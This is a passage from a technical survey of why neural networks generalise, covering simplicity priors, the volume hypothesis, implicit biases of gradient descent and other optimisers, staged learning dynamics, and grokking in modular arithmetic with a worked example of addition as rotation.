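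Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the scale-8 networks generalised much worse than the scale-1 networks. The function that scale-1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while scale-8 networks typically found more complex functions. The difference in test error shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly.

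An unbiased learner, included for comparison, picks uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data. This is equivalent to memorising the training data in a table and guessing at random on all other inputs, so its test error was no better than chance, even on the simplest target functions.

Large starting weights could also have raised test error by disrupting training. To see how much the prior explained, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without simulating any training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. They averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions they could find at that level. The predictions matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, at both weight scales and for training sets of different sizes. This match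 supports the prior as an explanation much more strongly than the difference in test error alone.

In another test they discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen cap. With 100 training inputs, the unbiased learner's error rose in proportion to the cap, which is consistent with the Occam bound. The scale-1 network's error hardly changed once the cap exceeded the target's complexity, because the network rarely learned very complex functions even without a cap.

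Experiments on images gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger starting weights and more layers led to higher test error. On MNIST, random networks with larger weights also computed more complex functions. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias lost much of their advantage. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so the argument that the same mechanism is at work depends on how closely these results resemble the seven-bit ones.

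### Which components make a network simple

Changing the activation function and the weight scale can remove the preference for simplicity, so this preference is not a property of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues looked for the components responsible by evaluating random networks on a grid of inputs and measuring the complexity of the resulting pattern.

The bias towards simple functions was strongest with ReLU. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Multiplying the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by ten multiplies its outputs by ten but leaves their shape the same. The same change makes a tanh layer steeper, so the complexity of tanh networks rose sharply with larger weights and more layers. Networks with sine or Gaussian activations behaved like tanh networks.

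Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the nonlinear step, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels at any depth. Gating, in which a network multiplies some of its internal values by others, raised complexity even in ReLU networks. Adding units to make a network wider let it represent more functions after training but did not make random networks more complex.

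Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves, and its random weights give every frequency the same average strength, so the functions it computes look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the network generalises so poorly that it is practically useless. So a network that can fit data by gradient descent will not necessarily generalise.

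Teney and colleagues also started an architecture biased towards simplicity from weights that computed a complex function, and training still did not produce complex solutions. The architecture therefore seems to influence the trained function directly, not only through the random function the network starts with. ReLU and residual connections may be popular because researchers spent decades keeping whatever worked on real data. But ReLU networks fail on some high-frequency tasks, such as certain modular sums, that networks with other activations can learn.

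Teney and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI. They drew new random weights 1,000 times, and each time they gave the model one random token and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the most probable next token. The resulting sequences were relatively easy to compress. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex.

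For functions of bits, transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, meaning that flipping one input bit seldom changes the output. This is partly because attention combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, and in a long input a single bit usually contributes little to each average. To compute parity, where every flip must reverse the answer, later layers have to magnify these differences, so small errors in the weights can spoil the result. This fits the proof in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that such solutions lie at steep minima. Few nearby settings of the weights work as well, so a random draw is unlikely to produce one.

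*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a stricter result for long inputs. A transformer with random weights almost certainly has at least one input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions without any such input occupy zero volume in the space of weights, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area, even though they make up about 37% of all functions of many bits.

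The theorem predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn the function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. In experiments, however, they learn it at practical input lengths, so the theorem is a poor guide to what transformers can learn from inputs of ordinary length. The preference for low sensitivity has practical drawbacks, for instance when some input bits are unreliable, as *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found.

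### Training as sampling from the prior

The prior can make predictions about unseen cases once there is some training data. Draw weights at random and discard every setting that fails to fit the training set S. The functions that remain follow the Bayesian posterior:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the probability that random weights fit all of S. Functions that fit S keep their relative probabilities from the prior, and all other functions have probability zero.

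P(S) also limits how often such a network will be wrong. A PAC-Bayes theorem that Valle-Pérez and colleagues use implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate ε of networks drawn from the posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of training examples. Suppose random weights fit 1,000 yes-or-no labels with probability 2^−100, and δ is 0.01. Then ε is at most about 8%. If all functions were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^−1000 and the limit would be about 51%, which is no better than tossing a coin. This is the Occam bound again, with the difficulty of fitting the data by chance in place of code length.

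Real training uses gradient descent, so the guarantee carries over only if gradient descent picks functions with roughly the same probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, which learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits from 10,000 training images. They counted each of the 2^100 possible labellings of 100 test images as a different function. They then trained the network a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and recorded how often each labelling appeared.

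Finding enough random weights that fit 10,000 images was infeasible, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers. A million samples from this model had an average error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for SGD. Both methods found the same 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two methods usually gave them probabilities within a factor of ten of each other.

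Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on images of clothing and for a text network on film reviews. Optimiser, batch size and learning rate had smaller effects. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. The weak point in this argument is its use of a Gaussian process, which estimates what random sampling would give in an infinitely wide network, whereas the networks trained with SGD were finite.

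### The volume hypothesis

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues avoided this approximation in 2022 by sampling finite networks. Their "Guess and Check" method draws random weights until the network fits the training data. They reported that these networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This led them to the volume hypothesis, which attributes generalisation to "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" of the space of weights (quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025). On this view, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find what random guessing would eventually find.

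Teney and colleagues could replicate the result with a different loss function, but not with their sine-wave architecture. The result therefore depends on how the architecture assigns functions to weights. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) likewise attribute large volumes to simplicity bias. Whether a region "generalises well" depends on the correct answers for unseen inputs, so its volume cannot explain why those answers tend to be simple.

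The original comparison between guessing and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was unfair because its starting weights put SGD at a disadvantage. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated it in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, using 2,000 small convolutional networks per method and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and guessing scored 82.8%. With a standard scale for the starting weights, SGD's score rose to 96.3%, while guessing was unaffected.

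The original weights were so large that a network gave extremely confident answers. Once it classified every training image correctly, its loss was close to zero, the gradients became tiny, and learning almost stopped. Guessing is unaffected, because scaling a ReLU network's weights up or down does not change which class gets the higher score. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved their test accuracy in nearly all cases.

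Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but made almost no difference to those of guessing. Deepening them worsened the results of guessing and either worsened those of SGD or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of examples.

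Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified network that multiplies several matrices to reconstruct a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements. They proved that guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well in this setting, so here it is provably necessary. But they also proved that, without nonlinear steps and with suitably normalised weights, guessing improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. Peleg and Hein measured the opposite effect of depth, though they warned against generalising from such small training sets.

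### Counting the networks that fit

Other experiments had supported the volume hypothesis. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that typical networks that fitted a small two-dimensional dataset of spirals also had very high test accuracy. In 2026, Yang and others (a different group from the one that measured description lengths) estimated volumes with techniques from molecular dynamics. According to Pakman and colleagues, the main finding of Yang's group was that in many tasks, typical networks that fitted the data generalised as well as or better than networks trained by carefully tuned SGD.

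Pakman and colleagues noticed that the studies with unfavourable results had used very few training examples, while those with favourable results had used many more. To cover the training set sizes in between, they needed to sample networks that fit hundreds of images, and guessing could never find such networks. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 so that they could measure the volume of a region by counting the weight settings in it. Their base network had 75,958 of these weights, giving 2^75,958 possible settings.

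They estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the settings and keeps a running estimate, g(A, Q), of how many have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At each step:

- The algorithm proposes flipping a few weights, typically three to nine, and calculates the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
- It accepts the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), which steers the walk away from combinations that have many settings.
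- It multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1, which discourages the walk from returning.

Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm then reduces the factor and repeats the walk to refine the estimates. The longest run took 645 hours. Among settings that classify every training image correctly, the most common test accuracy is the one that randomly guessing settings would almost certainly reach.

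For the base network on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed between 30 and 600 training images for a wider network and a deeper one, and for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The decline was not always steady; for the deeper network on MNIST, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Even so, the results largely reconcile the earlier studies. Gradient descent finds unusually good networks when there are only a handful of examples, and the typical network that fits the data performs closer to them as examples are added.

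Guessing among ten digits would score 10%. Random sampling closes 38% of the gap between that score and the accuracy of gradient descent with 30 images, and 83% with 600. By this measure, the architecture explains most of the generalisation in the larger training sets. However, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grows. When gradient descent uses small random batches instead of the full training set at each step, the ratio falls from 1.6 with 30 images to 1.4 with 600.

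The two kinds of network also differ in how well they retain the original task after memorising new data. In experiments on modular arithmetic, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled according to volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent with weight decay. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

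Pakman and colleagues counted solutions for small networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 training images, whereas ordinary networks have continuous weights and far more data. The near-perfect agreement on 10,000 digits suggests the gap may almost close, but this agreement depends on the infinite-width approximation. Nobody has yet counted the solutions of a full-sized network.

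## How gradient descent moves from simple to complex functions

Networks trained by gradient descent usually generalise better than randomly sampled networks that fit the same data, so gradient descent seems to add a bias of its own. For some small models, researchers can work out this bias exactly. It affects both which solution the network reaches and the order in which it learns the solution's parts.

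### The fit with the smallest norm

Suppose a linear model with two weights has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. It fits the example whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The weights (1, 2) satisfy this equation, but so do (5, 0), (3, 1) and infinitely many others. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

The bracket is a single number, so every step moves the weights forwards or backwards along the direction (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore always equal c × (1, 2) for some number c. With a learning rate of 0.1, c goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, so the weights approach (1, 2).

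The solution (1, 2) also has the smallest norm. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + k × (2, −1), and these two vectors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared norm is 5 + 5k², which is smallest when k is 0. The solution (5, 0) has k = 2 and a squared norm of 25. Gradient descent can reach it only from a starting point that already contains 2 × (2, −1), such as (4, −2), because no step changes the weights in the direction of (2, −1).

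The argument also works with more weights and examples, since every gradient is then a combination of the training inputs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) state the general result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, which is that for a linear model with squared loss and many exact fits, gradient descent from zero converges to the fit with the smallest norm. This happens even though the loss does not penalise large weights. A small norm is only one kind of simplicity. The solution (5, 0) has a larger norm than (1, 2), but it is simpler in the sense that it ignores the second input.

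### The classifier with the largest margin

Classification needs a different result because its usual loss has no minimum. A linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, predicts the sign of the score w·x, so it is right when m = y(w·x) is positive. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up w lowers the loss further, so gradient descent makes w grow without limit, even though only its direction affects the predictions.

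Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes maximum margin as playing the same role in classification as minimum norm does in linear regression.

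The examples nearest the boundary determine the result because each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m). If two examples have m = 5 and m = 10, the nearer one contributes about 150 times as much. Doubling the weights raises these values to 10 and 20, and the ratio to about 22,000. Eventually, only the nearest examples affect the boundary's direction.

The theorem holds for any starting weights, but it has several conditions:

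- Some linear classifier must separate the two classes perfectly.
- The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with an exponential tail like that of the logistic loss.
- The learning rate must be below a limit that depends on the data.
- The classifier must have no separate bias term, so its boundary passes through the origin.

Gradient descent also converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the distance. This slow convergence may be why networks can keep improving on test data long after they have stopped making training errors. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin is useful because standard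 theorems bound the error of large-margin classifiers on new data.

In 2020 Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. The conclusion is weaker because the weights converge to a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which a local maximum also meets, and there can be several such directions. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds that results of this kind do not describe which features the network learns.

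### The order of learning in a linear network

A network without nonlinear steps can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has, but the layers still affect how it learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how such a network learns in an idealised case.

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let p be the weight into the hidden unit and q the weight out of it, so that the network multiplies its input by a = pq. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss is ½(s − a)². With very small steps, gradient descent becomes

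τ·dp/dt = q(s − a)  and  τ·dq/dt = p(s − a)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and p² and q² both equal a. The product rule then gives

τ·da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

With a single weight w instead of two, the equation would be τ·dw/dt = s − w, and w would close the same fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time, whatever s is. In the two-layer network, the factor a slows learning while a is small. At first a grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so a larger s means faster growth. It then levels off as it approaches s.

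A larger linear network learns many such components at once. Each component links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. The components come from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into such pairs of patterns. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the equation above independently of the others. The time it takes to grow from a₀ to half its full strength is

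t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

If two components have full strengths of 4 and 1, both start at one millionth, and τ is 1, the stronger one reaches half its full strength at time 1.9 and the weaker one at time 6.9.

| Time | Strong component (s = 4) | Weak component (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
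| 5 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss drops suddenly twice, each time after a plateau. A network stopped at time 4 has learned only the strong component. Its weights amount to a matrix of rank one, which takes one input pattern and one output pattern to describe. The rank rises to two when the network learns the weak component, so the function becomes more complex as training goes on.

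Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree, like a family tree of species. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though their weights did not line up with the components. A tanh network also came fairly close, but Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depended on the task.

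### Plateaus and saddle points

Between times 3 and 5 in the example, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this account to networks with ReLU units, convolutions and attention.

The theory starts from the fact that a wide network can behave exactly like a narrow one. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Any point where a narrow network would stop learning therefore has counterparts in a wider network. These are usually saddle points, because the wider network's extra units could lower the loss.

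Small random weights are nearly zero, so training starts close to a network with no working units. In the cases Zhang, Saxe and Latham analysed, training then moves to a saddle point where the network behaves as if it had one or a few units, stays there for a while, and moves on to another saddle point where the network behaves as if it had more. Complexity here is the number of units a function needs. For a linear network this equals the rank, and for a simple ReLU network it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function. For attention it is the number of heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step.

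The delay between stages has different causes in different architectures. In linear networks, it comes from differences in strength between the components of the data. In a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax step, it comes from the starting weights. Each attention head there grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so a small initial lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.038.

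Simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed predictions based on this difference. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau except the initial one in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in attention because it brought the starting values closer together, while widening a linear network had little effect.

A network can make progress while its loss stays flat. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) surveys earlier work showing that when a network learns the parity of a few bits among many, a signal that separates the relevant bits from the rest grows slowly before the loss suddenly drops. Small transformers often develop a partial solution during the plateau, and *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* finds that a main cause of the delay is that they learn the right attention pattern slowly.

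### Where the proofs stop

The proofs cover much simpler networks than those in practical use. The exact formula for linear networks assumes squared loss, very small steps, uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham find saddle points in deep networks too, but they analyse how training moves between them only for certain two-layer networks, and parts of that analysis are heuristic. Many deep networks go through similar stages in simulations, but the explanation is still a conjecture.

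The theory also predicts when the stages disappear. A tanh network with small weights first learns a rank-one solution, as a linear network does. But because tanh is curved, units with proportional weights do not keep acting as a single unit, and nothing guides the network towards the next saddle point. Large random starting weights usually remove the stages in any architecture, because they are far from any configuration that acts like a narrow network.

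*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how training leaves the first saddle point, where all the weights are zero. Along the best escape route, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other in that layer. This is a mild preference for low rank, since it guarantees only a factor of two in the sixteenth layer.

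Most proofs about which features a network learns also restrict the data. For example, they assume that a straight boundary separates the classes, or that the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other or have very many dimensions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops these assumptions and still proves a simplicity bias for small starting weights, but it does not explicitly identify the features the network learns. Evidence about ordinary networks trained on real data has to come from experiments.

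### Simple functions first in nonlinear networks

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high frequencies had larger amplitudes. This tendency is known as spectral bias.

One explanation treats the network as infinitely wide. The weights then hardly move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its error splits into separate parts, each shrinking as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. If two parts have rates of 1 and 0.01, less than 1% of the fast part remains at time 5, compared with 95% of the slow part. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), this theory predicts a strong bias towards simple functions in common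 architectures. It also predicts smooth learning without plateaus. Networks can therefore learn simple functions first even without saddle-to-saddle stages.

Devansh Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on images after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on clean test images rose early in training, then fell as the networks memorised the random labels. If the networks had stored all their examples at the same rate, accuracy would not have peaked early. The peak probably occurred because examples with a common pattern move the weights in similar directions, while each random label moves them in a direction of its own.

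Networks also learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt (2023) replaced the images in each class of CIFAR-10 with random samples that had the same average and correlations between pairs of pixels, but no higher-order structure. They trained networks on these samples and tested them on real images. Early in training, these networks did as well as networks trained on the real images, but later they fell behind. This suggests that networks trained on real images use only averages and pairwise correlations at first.

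In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones that shared only simple statistics with the training set. The networks became good at classifying the artificial images early in training but later lost this ability, presumably because they had come to rely on structure that the artificial images lacked. Belrose and colleagues also edited images of one class to give them the averages and correlations of another. Networks early in training assigned the edited images to the other class.

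In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Riccardo Rende and colleagues found a similar order in transformers trained on text. They built copies of a text dataset that preserved only interactions involving up to a chosen number of words. The models stopped improving on low-order interactions while still learning higher-order ones.

People may learn in a similar order. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people sort cartoon bees into two groups using three features, such as wing length. A rule based on one feature was right for most of the bees but not all. Both the people and a small ReLU network learned to sort the bees that fitted this rule before they learned the exceptions.

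### Adam and Muon

Large models rarely train with plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Its first step therefore depends only on the sign of each gradient. In the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, using only the sign changes both weights equally, so from (0, 0) they would reach (5/3, 5/3) instead of the (1, 2) that plain gradient descent reaches. Weights with small gradients move as far as weights with large ones, so weak features have a better chance of being learned.

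Vasudeva and colleagues studied data where one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right, so the best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal position, while a simplified Adam without momentum learns a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights, but a two-layer network trained on 5,000 samples behaved the same way. Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher in that experiment.

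The difference was much larger when a simple feature stopped predicting the label. In one experiment, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner during training, and images of 1 and 2 had a green patch. The test images had the colours swapped. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of them correctly, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam. The SGD network also made the same prediction as a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

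Muon, a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4, goes further in equalising the components. It sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to approximately 1, so that every component learns at the same speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how a simplified version learns in linear networks. In the two-component example, the weights p and q would both grow at a constant rate, so a would grow as t² and reach s at time √s, in suitable units. The weak component (strength 1) would finish at time 1, before the strong one (strength 4) at time 2, and there would be no plateaus.

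This makes training faster, but it can also make the network memorise cases separately instead of finding a common rule. In one task, seven sources each coded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and a network had to turn each number into a fixed pattern at one of seven destinations, passing all the data through a shared hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. The network trained with SGD also got the unseen combinations right, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, just enough for the four numbers. The network trained with the simplified Muon fitted the 14 combinations equally well but did badly on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher rank.

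A small transformer trained with the full version of Muon showed the same weakness. It had to continue sequences that went round a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, whereas the Muon model did poorly on −2.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it and Muon did better. This helps explain why Vasudeva and colleagues found SGD at a disadvantage. Learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature is the right one and hurts otherwise. All these tasks are small, though, and nobody yet knows how to train the largest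 models stably with SGD, so the same comparison can't yet be made for them.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. At each step it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, argue that differences in stability between minima strengthen simplicity bias. Ordinary gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the learning rate times the largest curvature is below 2; at sharper minima, each step overshoots by more than the last. With small random batches, stability also depends on whether the loss curves in the same directions for different examples. These directions don't overlap in a network that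 stores each example in a separate hidden unit, so its solution is less stable than one that uses the same features for many examples. Chang and Khanna constructed solutions to a simple task that were all equally flat but used different numbers of inputs. In their analysis, SGD is more stable at the solutions that use fewer inputs, and SAM widens the difference.

Chang and Khanna's experiments only weakly support their theory. In a two-layer network, the number of components needed to capture 90% of the variation in the learned features fell only from 6.2 with SGD to 5.6 with the strongest SAM setting. The measured overlap between examples halved, although the theory predicts that SAM favours overlap. They argue that flatter solutions need less overlap to be stable.

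In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a simplified attention model, where SAM has a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent and generalises better for that reason. But they define simplicity bias as learning simpler features earlier, whereas Chang and Khanna count the features in the final solution. The two results may both hold, because SAM could in principle learn features at more equal speeds and still end up using fewer of them.

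### Starting weights and attention

The size of the starting weights can change the outcome even when the optimiser stays the same. In the two-component example, starting at one thousandth instead of one millionth shortens the delay between the two components from 5.0 to 2.4. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that increasing the size of the random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus, though at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) recounts how the scale of a transformer's starting weights can influence whether it learns a generalising or a memorising solution.

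Transformers also start with a simple form of attention. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains that with small random weights, a head's comparisons between positions all give values near zero, so the head gives every earlier position about the same weight. To pick out one word, the head has to learn to weight positions unequally. Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues note that many sudden improvements in transformers coincide with the emergence of attention focused on a few positions, and that longer sequences delay these improvements.

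The relative size of the starting weights in different layers can also affect which solution a model learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied two-layer transformers on tasks that a single attention layer can solve. Some of the trained models left the second layer unused, while others used it to make their predictions more accurate. Changing the scale of one layer's starting weights relative to the other's could steer a model towards either solution. On longer inputs, the two-layer solution worked better than the simpler one in some tasks and worse in others.

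## Modular arithmetic: from a memorised table to an algorithm

Modular arithmetic is the task where researchers have most closely tracked how a network goes from memorising a table to using a rule. The tables are small enough to test every entry, and the mathematics is familiar enough for researchers to recognise an algorithm in the weights.

### The first grokking experiment

Power and colleagues introduced the word "grokking" for generalisation that happens long after a network has fitted its training data. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x, modulo 97, when multiplied by y. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by 0 is undefined. They trained a small two-layer transformer on half of these entries.

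The network answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half of the table for the first 100,000 steps, and it approached perfect accuracy there only near step one million. Its loss on these unseen entries rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000 before falling. Anyone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

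Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together, but as data was removed the delay grew steeply. One task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of that table, removing one percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table takes five to eight times as long to generalise as one trained on 30%, although the time needed to fit the training data hardly changes.

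Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition. The numbers formed a line, each 8 larger than the one before. The network had evidently learned something about the order of the symbols, but the plot did not show how it used this to add.

### Addition as rotation

On a clock face, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because adding hours means adding angles and a full turn changes nothing. Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 on the same principle:

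1. The embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns for each input symbol, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle. The angle w is k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention step and the hidden layer after it compute the coordinates of the combined angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

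   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies in parallel and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 becomes the angle 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 becomes 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The formulas in step 2 give

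cos: (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

sin: (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The two original angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn more, but a full turn leads back to the same point, so no step has to subtract 7.

Step 3 then scores the seven possible answers:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
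|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
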